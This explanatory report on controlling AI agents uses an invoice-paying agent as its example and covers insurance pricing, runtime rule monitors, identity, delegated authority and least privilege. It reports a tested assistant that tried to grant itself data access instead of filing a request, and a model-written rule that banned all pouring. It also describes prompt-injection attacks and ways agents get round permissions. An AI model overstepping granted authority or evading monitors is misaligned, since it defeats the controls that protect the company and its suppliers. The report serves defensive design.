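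The general liability exclusions matter little to the invoice company, since a diverted payment is not an injury or property damage. Its cyber policy is more relevant, but Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains that most such policies are written for a specific security event, such as an attack on a server. An agent can cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it. In the $5 million diversion, the thief may have only sent an email, and the agent would have used valid bank access. The company and its insurer could easily disagree about whether that was a security event.

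Specialist insurers are trying to fill the gap. Armilla AI (2026) offers cover of up to $25 million per organisation, including for claims over an agent's incorrect decisions or improper use of tools. *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) announced a combined arrangement that separates AI liability from cyber cover and sets rules in advance for dividing losses that involve both.

A policy from Cowbell, available to small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027, matches the invoice agent most closely. It is designed to cover agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval, and could cover misdirected transactions, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. To claim for a missing approval, a company would presumably need a clear rule requiring the approval and a reliable trace showing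 that nobody gave it.

Insurers can also inspect the AI systems they cover. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests models for vulnerabilities and assesses whether a client's risk management follows international standards before it agrees to cover the client. Armilla refuses to cover some uses, including medical diagnosis. It says each policy includes an independent certification of the AI system. An insurer that will pay for failures has a strong reason to look for them, although it also wants to sell the policy. A certificate can go out of date with the next model update.

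The specialist market is still small. Newsmax cites a Deloitte projection that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion worldwide by 2032. Munich Re put the cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025, and cyber insurers have decades of incidents to learn from.

### Pricing an agent from its traces

Charging every user of the same AI agent the same premium would ignore most of what determines the risk. Deleting a file may cause no loss in a test environment but could be disastrous in a bank. Xu and colleagues therefore propose trace-economic underwriting, which sets premiums using the agent's trace and the value of what it could damage.

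Their insured unit is an episode, consisting of one customer, one task, the trace, the assets at risk and the loss the contract would cover. The calculation has four steps:

1. Software sorts every action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting.
2. It scores each action for how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it occurs and how clearly the evidence would link a loss to it. It then multiplies the result by a score for irreversibility. Reading scores zero on irreversibility, so it adds no risk, while a completed payment scores 0.9 and a permanent deletion scores 1.
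3. It combines the average score with the average of the worst fifth of actions, so that many harmless steps cannot hide one dangerous step.
4. It converts the combined score into a chance of loss, then uses the customer's assets and the policy's deductible and limit to estimate what the insurer would pay.

The premium is:

Premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

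The loading θ adds a margin to the expected loss. The tail loading λ adds a charge for the money an insurer must keep available to cover unusually high losses.

One example is a coding agent that repairs a program and then updates a live database. Eight of its ten actions carry no risk. The database update accounts for almost all the risk, because the agent overwrites real records without a trial run. The method estimates a 22.1% chance of a $29,200 loss, or $6,453 on average, and sets a premium of $12,324. That premium uses an average loss of $18,327 in the worst 5% of cases. This average appears too low, because if 22.1% of cases lose $29,200, then every case in the worst 5% does too. Using $29,200 instead, the same formula gives a premium of about $15,600.

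#### How strong the results are

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 episodes. A flat premium missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, and pricing from traces cut that error to $569. Under the flat premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial customers received an implicit subsidy of up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would have reason to leave, which would push the premium up for everyone who remained.

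The $569 figure is weak evidence of how accurate real premiums would be. The simulation assigns each episode a true probability of failure and generates the trace's risk features from that probability with some noise, so a method that reads those features will recover much of the answer. On 5,000 real coding traces, the risk score had a 63.7% chance of ranking a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success (an AUC of 0.637), only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

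The test of loss prevention used 1,000 real traces of coding agents. Accurate pricing alone left the worst losses unchanged, because a premium only determines who pays for them. When the method also triggered a review or other control wherever the expected saving exceeded the cost, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. The method intervened in 18.8% of episodes, while stopping every dangerous type of action required intervention in 25.7% and left larger losses.

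These savings are also estimates, because nobody observed the losses or saw a review prevent them. Xu and colleagues assigned dollar values using rules based partly on public incidents. An expert who audited 300 traces left 295 labels unchanged, but found the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing in only 53.7% of them and partly convincing in the rest. Only 41 of the 1,000 traces had a financial customer profile, the one closest to the invoice agent.

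No insurer has yet published closed claims for AI agents that could settle these questions. Xu and colleagues accept this and present their results as evidence about which pricing policies work better, not as rates an insurer should charge.

#### Why an unrestricted agent is so hard to price

The method depends on comparing an agent's work with similar past work. Xu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an insurer needs more past episodes as the number of features describing a trace grows. A defined role limits those features by fixing the task, the tools and the length of the trace. An insurer cannot verify any such limit for an agent that may use any tool for any purpose.

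They conclude that an insurer cannot defensibly price an unrestricted agent. Their argument is partly about contracts. An insurer could reduce any trace to a few numbers and make a prediction from them, but a customer could not tell which activities the premium covered, and a claims adjuster could not explain why a trace belonged in one risk group rather than another.

Insurers sometimes cover unusual risks by relying on judgment and capping the payout, and Armilla already sells broad AI cover this way. But the cap protects only the insurer. If an unrestricted agent causes $100 million of damage and the policy pays $25 million, someone else bears the other $75 million.

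### A premium for the invoice agent

The invoice agent has a defined role, so the formula can be used to price its risk. Its expected annual loss is $625,000, and a 20% loading raises this to $750,000.

Because a diversion happens in 10% of years, the worst 5% of years all include one. The average loss in those years is $5 million plus the usual $125,000, or $5.125 million. A tail loading of 5% of that average adds $256,250, which brings the annual premium to about $1.01 million.

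Suppose the company adds a limit that stops any diversion at $50,000, such as a cap on payments to recently changed accounts. The expected loss falls to $130,000, or $156,000 with the 20% loading. The average loss in the worst years falls to $175,000, which adds $8,750 to the premium. The new premium is about $165,000.

The limit therefore saves the company about $840,000 a year in premiums, even though it does nothing about routine breaches. It may also make the agent worth using. If the agent saves $600,000 a year in staff time, it is profitable only at the lower premium, and only if the limit costs less than $435,000 a year to run.

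The 5% tail loading is generous to the company. Xu and colleagues mainly tested loadings of 30% and 100%.

| Tail loading | Premium without the limit | Premium with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.01 million | $165,000 |
| 30% | $2.29 million | $209,000 |
| 100% | $5.88 million | $331,000 |

With a 100% loading, the premium without the limit is higher than the company's loss in its worst year, so no sensible company would buy the policy. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, premiums with a 30% loading covered claims and costs only 23.8% of the time. A 100% loading raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

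The limit also makes the missing data less important, because if each diversion is known to be small, misjudging how often they happen has little effect on the premium. Nobody knows whether the yearly chance of a diversion is really 10%. Without the limit, the premium should be about $706,000 if the chance is 5% and about $1.61 million if it is 20%. With the limit, those premiums are $162,000 and $171,000.

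### When many agents fail together

A 5% tail loading can be enough if the insurer has many customers whose losses are independent. Suppose it insures 100 companies like this one, without the limit, and collects about $101 million in premiums. On average, ten of them suffer a diversion each year. In the worst 5% of years, the average is between 16 and 17, and total losses are about $95 million, which the premiums still cover, not counting the insurer's own costs.

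But the companies may all use the same model. Weil and colleagues warn that one model's failure could affect many applications at once. If an update made every agent vulnerable to the same false email, the insurer might go nine years without a diversion and then have 100 in the tenth. The average annual loss would be the same as before, but in the tenth year the insurer would owe $512.5 million and have collected $101 million.

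Adding customers does not solve this. When losses are independent, the average loss per customer becomes less uncertain as the insurer signs up more customers. But Xu and colleagues show that a shared shock keeps the variance of that average at or above q(1 − q) × d², where q is the yearly chance of the shock and d is the difference between the average loss with and without it. Here q is 10% and d is $5 million, so the standard deviation is at least $1.5 million per customer, however many customers the insurer has.

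According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but he was concerned about a failure in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once. Xu and colleagues suggest limits on cover, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop for such losses. Limits and exclusions leave the loss with the insurer's customers and the people they harm, and a public backstop passes it to taxpayers.

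A limit on the agent reduces the loss itself. If all 100 companies capped each diversion at $50,000, the shared failure would cost the insurer $17.5 million against about $16.5 million in premiums, a shortfall of about $1 million instead of $412 million. The limit must keep working when the model fails, so it cannot depend on the same model's judgment about which payments to allow.

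## Writing rules that a machine can check

If a payment limit has to keep working when the model fails, ordinary software must be able to apply it. A clerk who is told to "get approval for large payments" can ask a manager what counts as large, but software needs an exact amount, a way to check whether someone approved the payment, and an instruction for what to do if nobody did.

### From a sentence to a rule

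A rule that software can check has a trigger, a condition, a set of required facts and a response. The trigger is the event that starts the check, such as an attempt to send a payment. The software then uses the required facts to test whether the payment meets the condition. If it doesn't, the response might be to block the payment, hold it or ask a person.

Writing a rule in this form exposes gaps in the original sentence. The invoice company's $10,000 rule leaves room for split payments. It also does not specify how to treat an invoice in euros or whether an approval still counts if the amount later changes. If managers don't settle these questions, whoever programs the check will have to guess.

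The company might settle them as follows. The trigger for all three rules is an attempt to send a payment.

| Rule | Condition for sending | Facts needed at that moment | Response if the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The supplier is on the approved list | The supplier's identity; the current list, with expiry dates | Block |
| $10,000 | The total paid on the invoice, including this payment, is at most $10,000, or a valid approval exists | Earlier payments on the invoice; the exchange rate; who approved which supplier, account and amount | Hold and ask an approver |
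| Call-back | The account is the last one confirmed, or an employee has confirmed the new one by phone | The last confirmed account number; who called, when, and on which number | Hold and ask an employee to call |

The software sends a payment only if it passes every test:

Send = listed AND (total ≤ $10,000 OR approved) AND (same account OR called back)

Suppose the agent tries to pay $12,000 to a listed supplier. A manager has approved the payment, but the account number is new and nobody has called the supplier to confirm it. The payment passes the supplier and approval tests but fails the call-back test, so the software holds it.

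The facts should come from somewhere other than the agent. If the agent reports that a supplier is on the list, the software is checking only that report. It also helps to choose facts that software can establish without judgment, such as whether two account numbers match.

The company must decide in advance what the software does when a fact the rule depends on is missing, for example because the approval database is offline. Blocking payments delays suppliers, while sending them leaves the rule unenforced until the database is back.

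### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider works out which rules software can enforce by watching a program run. His monitor observes one run and halts the program just before a step that would break the rule. It has no information about future steps or other possible runs. Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens".

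More precisely, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point from which nothing can repair the breach:

If a run σ breaks the rule, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that every run starting with σ′ also breaks the rule.

The $10,000 rule fits this definition because the approval must come before the payment. Once the agent has sent $12,000 without approval, no later event makes the run compliant. If the rule only required every large payment to be approved at some point, a manager could always approve the payment later, so the monitor would never have to halt the agent.

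Schneider represents these rules as small state machines. In one example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The machine starts in a state that permits everything, moves to another state when the program reads a file, and then rejects any attempt to send. The call-back rule can work the same way for each supplier. A new account number moves the supplier from "confirmed" to "unconfirmed", where the monitor rejects payments, and a recorded call moves it back. The monitor only has to store one state per supplier, not everything the agent has done.

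A halting monitor cannot enforce a promise that something good will eventually happen, such as "we will pay every valid invoice". However long a supplier has waited, the payment could still arrive tomorrow, so no finite run proves a breach. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering it, but cannot stop the seller from doing nothing.

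Adding a calendar deadline to a rule does not make it enforceable by halting the agent. "We will pay within 30 days" is a safety property, since a breach is definite on day 31, but the deadline will still pass if the agent is halted. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counted program steps instead, the monitor could enforce it by stopping the program. The invoice company would do better with an alarm on day 25 and an employee who can make the payment.

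Software can also easily satisfy a safety property by doing too little. For example, software that blocks every payment complies with all three invoice rules. Anyone judging a set of rules therefore has to measure how much legitimate work still gets done.

### What a monitor gains by editing actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study monitors that can hold back a program's actions and insert their own. They require that everything the monitor releases obey the rule, and that the monitor release a run that already obeys the rule unchanged or in an equivalent form. A monitor that blocks everything therefore does not qualify.

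Suppose the company requires the agent to finish each batch of payments by checking its total against the ledger. Once the agent makes a payment, the run breaks the rule until the check takes place, so a halting monitor would have to block the first payment. An editing monitor can instead record the payments as pending while the agent continues as if it had sent them. The monitor releases the batch only if the check takes place and the totals match, much as a database makes a transaction final only when every step has succeeded.

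Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for what they call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when it returns to compliance infinitely often. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some rules about eventual outcomes, such as a rule that any program that takes an action must eventually perform an audit.

The rule "Every invoice we accept will eventually be paid" generally does not qualify. New invoices can keep arriving before the agent has paid the old ones, so some invoice may always be outstanding, even if the agent pays each one in turn. Ligatti and colleagues show this with a program that keeps opening new resources before it closes earlier ones.

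Their method also requires actions that the monitor can hold back. A monitor cannot hold back an email until it sees the reply, because the reply comes only after the email is sent. The company can hold a transfer while it checks a ledger, but not if the check depends on the supplier confirming that the money arrived. A monitor also cannot insert a payment without the key the bank requires.

### Rules that compare many runs

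A single run cannot show whether an agent has followed certain rules. Suppose a company promises that its agent will not treat suppliers differently because of their nationality. The agent questions an invoice from a foreign supplier, which may be reasonable. To find out whether nationality made the difference, an auditor has to know what the agent would have done with the same invoice from a domestic supplier.

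*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a requirement on a whole set of runs, such as secure information flow or a service-level agreement. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys languages for writing such requirements and methods for checking them. The invoice company could start by switching off the payment tool and having the agent process two copies of an invoice that differ only in the supplier's nationality. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the test needs many such pairs.

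Equal treatment of groups is easier to enforce when it depends only on counts within one continuing series of decisions. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes software that steps in during the series to keep the gap between two groups within a limit at set intervals. For small and large suppliers, the rule might be:

|share of large suppliers paid on time − share of small suppliers paid on time| ≤ 5 percentage points

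*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that rejecting everyone satisfies a rule of this kind, which here would mean paying every supplier late. It also warns that results can pass in every period and still be badly biased overall. For example, in January the agent might pay 90 of 100 large suppliers and 9 of 10 small ones on time, or 90% of each. In February, when it has a backlog, it might pay 1 of 10 large suppliers and 10 of 100 small ones on time, or 10% of each. Neither month shows a gap, but over the two months the agent has paid 83% of large suppliers on time and only 17% of small ones.

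The methods are still new. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) identifies only one earlier work that enforces fairness while a system is running. The earlier method guarantees fairness at fixed intervals, whereas the 2026 method makes fairness highly probable in the short term and adds a long-run guarantee.

### Rule languages for agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a language whose rules closely follow the structure described above. One of their examples makes an agent ask its user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. In the same format, the $10,000 rule would be:

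```
rule @large_payment
trigger Pay
check
  invoice_total_over_10000
  !has_valid_approval
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and the response applies only if both conditions are true. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a different action or have the agent's model reconsider its plan. Programmers still have to write the code behind each condition, so a rule that is easy to read can still rely on faulty code to check whether an approval is valid.

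Wang and colleagues report that their rules stopped over 90% of unsafe programs from a coding agent. In their results by category, the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault. Most of the remaining misses were programs that leak information through side effects such as timing, where the rules caught 3 of 25. Reviewers let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they were harmless, so about one alert in six was false. The researchers also wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results are better evidence that the rule language can express known hazards than that it will catch new ones.

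In a test with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task. They also reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.62% to 54.26%.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what an agent may do with each tool. A rule allows or forbids a tool call according to the call's arguments, so it could allow payments only to a particular account. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, but one that adds any needs approval.

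Progent's main tests involved prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. With agents built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the rules cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another. These results are fairly strong because the software approved every request for more permissions, as a careless user might. Only 6% of proposed changes on the first benchmark would have expanded the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion of permissions, no attacks succeeded.

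The solver guarantees that permissions cannot grow without approval, but not that the original permissions were right. Shi and colleagues also do not try to prevent harm that an agent can do within its permissions. If the invoice agent is allowed to pay any listed supplier, Progent would not stop it from paying the wrong one.

Companies can also use Cedar, a general language for access rules developed at Amazon. Amazon's AgentCore platform applies Cedar rules to agents' tool calls. Shi and colleagues argue that existing policy languages do not suit agents because an agent's needs change during a task. This objection matters for a general assistant, but less for the invoice agent, whose three rules are the same for every payment.

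| Language | What a rule can examine | If no rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The planned action and the run so far | The action goes ahead |
| Progent | The tool and its arguments | The software blocks the action |
| Cedar | Who is acting, the action, its target and any facts supplied with the request | The software blocks the action |

The last column matters most when a developer adds a tool that nobody has written rules for. AgentSpec would let the agent use it, while Progent and Cedar would block it until someone wrote a rule.

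### Letting a model write the rule or judge the action

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from examples and safety guidelines. Its rules caught 87.26% of risky programs, but some rules covered only the sensitive files in the examples and missed similar ones. For the household robot, o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. In a driving test, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. One rule applied the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane.

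A reviewer could have found that last mistake by reading the rule before anyone used it. This is a considerable advantage over asking a model to judge each action as it happens, because a mistake then affects a real payment. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) considers even hand-written Progent policies prone to error, despite tools that check them. It also criticises Progent's model-written updates for relying on careful prompting, and recommends that a separate model, isolated from the agent, evaluate those updates.

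A model judge can apply a rule that nobody has formalised. The company could give it the payment policy in plain English and have it pass or reject each payment. But because breaches are rare, even an accurate judge would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of breaches and wrongly rejects 5% of proper payments. If one of the day's 1,000 payments is a breach, the judge would reject about 51, of which 50 would be proper. An employee reviewing these rejections may soon stop checking them closely.

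Real error rates can be worse. Shi and colleagues tested three trained detectors of prompt injection and found high rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. These were specialised classifiers, so the result does not show how well a current general-purpose model would judge a payment policy. Using a model to judge also takes longer than checking a fixed condition, which AgentSpec does in 1 to 3 milliseconds.

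The company could limit the harm from a judge's mistakes by letting the judge hold payments but not release them, as Progent lets a model remove permissions but not add them. If the judge missed a suspicious email, the call-back rule would still hold a payment to the new account.

### "Act reasonably" and law-following AI

Some rules have no exact boundary. Lawyers call words such as "reasonable" open-textured because nobody can list in advance every case they cover. A company that must take reasonable care with new suppliers could still formalise a minimum, such as checking that the supplier is a registered business and calling it on a published number. An agent that skips one of these steps has clearly broken the company's rule. But an agent that completes them all may still have acted unreasonably, for example by paying a supplier with 12 employees for 10,000 office chairs.

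In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that in high-stakes settings, such as government, developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and to refuse illegal instructions. They think current models can read and reason about laws as written, so it is no longer necessary to translate a few laws into code, as earlier scholars mostly imagined. They would also impose legal duties directly on AI agents.

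The proposal covers a case that the invoice company's own rules miss. Suppose a director adds his brother's shell company to the approved list and tells the agent to pay it $9,000 a month for work nobody does. Every payment would pass all three tests because the company writes the rules and controls the list. An agent that followed the law would refuse if it recognised the fraud.

Because lawyers disagree about what the law requires, a cautious agent might refuse many lawful instructions. Limiting the duty to core laws and high-stakes settings reduces this problem, and the agent could refer doubtful cases to a person. But the agent would have to decide which cases are doubtful, and that is also open to interpretation.

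Many crimes depend on what someone knew or intended, and it is unclear whether an AI system has intentions in the legal sense. The law could instead use an objective test, such as what a careful accountant with the same information would have noticed. Courts already apply similar tests in negligence cases.

Verification is the harder problem. A developer can train a model to follow the law and test it on many cases, but those tests only show how often it complies, whereas a fixed check guarantees compliance for the actions it covers. Law-following would therefore be most useful as an addition to fixed rules, for harms that nobody thought to write a rule about.

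### How rules fail

Even an exact rule can fail if it defines the action too narrowly. Schneider notes that a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send one, some of which may be buried deep in the system. Similarly, if the invoice company's definition of "pay" covers only bank transfers, an agent that can also issue refunds could refund $50,000 without approval.

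Rules can also conflict when one requires an action that another forbids. The three invoice rules are compatible because each one only forbids something, so an agent that pays nobody satisfies them all. But suppose the company adds a rule that invoices must be paid within 30 days. If a supplier changes its bank details and doesn't answer the phone for a month, the agent must break either the deadline or the call-back rule. The company should decide beforehand which takes priority. Here it should be the call-back rule, since a late payment is easier to put right than a stolen one.

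Permissions and bans can also conflict, and the outcome depends on how the software combines them. Schneider's monitors allow a step only if every rule allows it. In Progent, a ban overrides a permission in the same set of rules. If an organisation ranks several sets, Progent follows the highest-ranked one that explicitly allows or forbids the tool call. If the finance department's top-ranked rules allowed every payment to a listed supplier, the software would never check those payments against a call-back rule in a lower-ranked set.

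A correct rule can give the wrong answer when its facts are out of date. If the payment software copies the approved list every midnight, a supplier removed at nine in the morning can still be paid for another 15 hours. Approvals can also go out of date. A manager might approve a $12,000 invoice on Monday, and the supplier's account number might change on Tuesday. If the approval records only the invoice number, it will still look valid on Wednesday. The $10,000 rule in the table above therefore needs the approval to record the account and amount too.

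The most difficult failures come from steps that are each allowed but harmful together. Suppose the agent is allowed to add suppliers to the approved list and to pay any supplier on it. It could then add a thief and pay the thief $8,000 without breaking the supplier rule or the $10,000 rule. Accountants have long prevented this by giving the two tasks to different people.

Software can enforce the same separation if its rules take earlier steps into account. For example, Nian and colleagues describe a rule that forbids outside network calls after an agent has accessed a certain class of data, unless the data has been sanitised. AgentSpec can examine earlier steps in the same run, but the agent might add the supplier in one run and pay it three weeks later in another. The company can therefore store who added each supplier in the supplier's record. A check on a single payment can then reject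 any supplier that the agent added and no employee has confirmed.

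## Limiting what the system is able to do

A rule against paying suppliers that the agent added works only if the company's records distinguish the agent from employees. If the agent logs in with a clerk's password, any supplier it adds will look like the clerk's work, and the payment will go through. The company therefore has to give the agent its own identity before it can limit what the agent does.

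### Giving the agent its own identity

Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed agent identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An identifier shows people and services that they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one. It can come with details of the underlying model, the developer, the deployer and the user. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), a follow-up led by Chan, proposes a separate identifier for each running copy of a system. Suppose the invoice company runs three copies of its agent, and one starts following instructions hidden in an invoice. The company can use that copy's identifier to suspend it and find every payment it made.

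In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends a separate identity for every agent. An agent doing a job for the business, like the invoice agent, should have only the permissions that job requires. An agent doing a task for one employee should also attach that employee's identity to each request, so that it can do only what both have permission to do. Thakker rules out letting the agent use the employee's login, because the agent would gain access to everything the employee can reach and nobody could tell their actions apart.

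An agent's identity should also point to a person who is accountable for the agent. Singapore's government framework for agents treats identity as a way to track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. The invoice company's register might list the company as deployer, the head of accounts as owner, the developer, and the exact model version. If the head of accounts leaves, someone else has to take over as owner. The owner should review the agent's permissions again if the developer updates the model.

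Outsiders also need a way to verify an identifier, since anyone can copy a name. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its web requests so that websites can confirm where they came from. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, so a thief who copies them cannot use them elsewhere. These measures prevent impersonation, but they don't detect misbehavior by the genuine agent.

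Separate identities create administrative work, especially when a system starts and stops thousands of short-lived agents. They can also reveal to outsiders which employee is behind a request. Signs that the arrangement is failing usually appear in the register and logs, such as several agents sharing one account or an active agent whose listed owner left the company months ago.

### Passing on narrow authority that expires

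Knowing who an agent is does not establish what it is allowed to do. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request.

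The article recommends recording four things before the agent acts: the agent, the user's account, the item and the single action the user has confirmed. The agent's authority to take that action expires if unused, and the receiving system accepts it only once. If the reply is lost and the agent sends an identical request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

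Single-use authorization is particularly useful for payments. Without it, an invoice agent that tries again after the bank's reply times out might pay a supplier $12,000 twice. The company could authorize one payment of $12,000, on one invoice, to one account, before five o'clock. A change to any of these details would require a new authorization.

South, Marro and colleagues explain how to build such arrangements from existing web login standards in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They use three tokens, which are signed digital documents that a service can check for tampering:

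- an identity token for the user;
- an identity token for the agent;
- a delegation token that links the two, sets limits on what the agent may do and has an expiry date.

When the agent makes a request, the service checks the signatures, confirms that this agent received the authority and compares the request with the limits. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, it should pass on only part of its authority. An agent that reads a scanned invoice, for instance, needs access to that document but no power to pay anyone.

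A valid token is evidence that an agent had permission to act, but it doesn't show what the agent did next. Nian and colleagues criticise South and colleagues' proposal for covering only the moment of authorisation. An auditor might establish that the invoice agent had authority to make a payment without learning whether it did so, or which other agent prompted it.

Narrow authority also limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. Suppose a token permits payments of up to $10,000 each to any account, and the agent usually makes two a minute. At that rate, a thief could move $9.6 million in an eight-hour day, but only $200,000 if the token expired after ten minutes. If the token covered a single payment to a supplier's confirmed account, the thief could only make that payment.

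Thakker recommends combining short-lived credentials with a proxy, a separate program that attaches the credential to each request so that the agent never sees it. The proxy can still cause harm if it attaches credentials to the agent's requests without checking them. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone steers a trusted program into using its powers for the wrong party. Short-lived credentials also help little if the agent holds a second token that lets it keep renewing them.

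Token expiry can interrupt work. An invoice that waits overnight for a missing document may need new approval in the morning. Employees who find this annoying may extend the tokens' lifetimes, so a six-month token for a ten-minute task is a sign that the control is failing.

#### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies signed delegation to purchases, using mandates to record what a person authorised. A shopper who is present signs a cart mandate with the exact items and price. A shopper who will be absent signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry time. A separate payment mandate shows the payment network and the card issuer that an agent took part.

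The invoice company could use signed mandates for the approvals its $10,000 rule already requires. The payment software would then reject the transfer if the agent changed the invoice, amount or account number after the manager signed.

However, a signature cannot prove that the account belongs to the supplier. If a thief's account number is already on the invoice when the manager signs, the mandate is valid and the thief gets the money, so the company still needs the call-back check. The company also needs its bank to support mandates and reject payments without one. Until the bank does, anyone who reaches it directly can pay without a mandate.

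### US standards in late 2026

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes much of the country's technical guidance, is still working out how to handle agent identity. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which lists basic questions such as what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should outlast a task and how to revoke an agent's keys.

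An August post from NIST warned companies against bringing old security habits to agents. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post criticised shared logins, long-lived keys and excessive permissions. An agent with too much access may find credentials that were left unprotected and use them to gain more access. NIST described a "flight plan" as one alternative to asking for approval at every step. A person approves a range of actions in advance, and the agent must stay within it.

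On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under these principles, every agent should have an accountable identity that people can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what it is allowed to do should be separate from what it decides to try. More than 600 responses to the February paper helped to shape the principles.

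NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. One existing extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, lets a request name a single action on a single item. Another makes a stolen token harder to use by tying it to a key that the rightful holder keeps. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples, but has not yet published the guide. A vendor's claim to follow NIST's principles does not establish what happens when a token expires or someone copies it, so a company buying an agent in late 2026 should ask the vendor to demonstrate both cases.

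### Restricting tools and data

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to distinguish what an agent can access from what it is authorized to do, and to back written instructions with technical limits. An instruction to pay only listed suppliers is weak protection if the agent also has a bank login that allows payments to anyone. Least privilege addresses this by removing access that the agent has no authority to use.

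Singapore's framework tells developers to limit each agent's tools in this way and to enforce the limits through authentication. China's industry ministry has issued similar advice and recommends against giving agents administrator rights. Developers cannot do all of this work, because only the deployer knows which records a particular job requires. For the invoice agent, the division might be:

| Task | What the agent gets | What the company withholds |
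|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Read access to the invoice mailbox | Other mailboxes and the ability to send email |
| Match orders | Read access to open orders | The ability to create or change orders |
| Handle new bank details | The ability to propose a change | The ability to apply it |
| Pay suppliers | A tool that submits an invoice number and amount | The bank login, refunds and a free choice of account |

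The third row follows Thakker's advice that agents managing computer infrastructure should have separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. The measure in the last row makes some breaches impossible. If the payment software looks up the account number itself, a false invoice cannot lead the agent to enter a different one.

Safin and Balta point out that what an agent can do depends on the information it can see as much as on its tools. An agent with no access to payroll records cannot leak them. Reading is mostly harmless unless the agent also has a way to send the information somewhere. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) classes 44 of 69 tools from a set of test environments as local reads, such as looking through the user's own mail or calendar, and 24 as writes or outward actions. The remaining tool,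 which opens web pages, has its own class because an agent can send private data out as part of a web address.

The invoice agent could also leak confidential text by putting it in the reference field that bank transfers usually include. The payment software can prevent this by filling in the invoice number itself.

Tight restrictions also block legitimate work. The same paper derives an agent's permissions from a plan, and finds that a plan inevitably omits some tools the agent needs or sets an order the agent doesn't follow. A second model then reviews the blocked calls and can allow those the task requires. This restores some usefulness, but makes the limit depend partly on a model's judgment. The invoice company has a simpler option because its work is so repetitive. A clerk can handle the exceptions, such as a supplier's credit note when the agent has no refund tool.

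Access logs show when the restrictions are wrong. If they are too tight, the agent keeps making calls that the software refuses, and employees finish its tasks by hand. If they are too loose, some permissions go unused for months. Activity by the agent under another identity is more serious, because it means the agent has found a way round its permissions.

### Capping amounts and rates

An agent with the right tools can still use them too often. If only the value of each payment or only the number of payments is capped, the other remains unlimited.

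Suppose the company's payment software allows a burst of B payments at once and then r payments a minute. If M is the largest payment that needs no approval, and an employee takes t minutes to stop the agent, the most it can send without approval in that time is:

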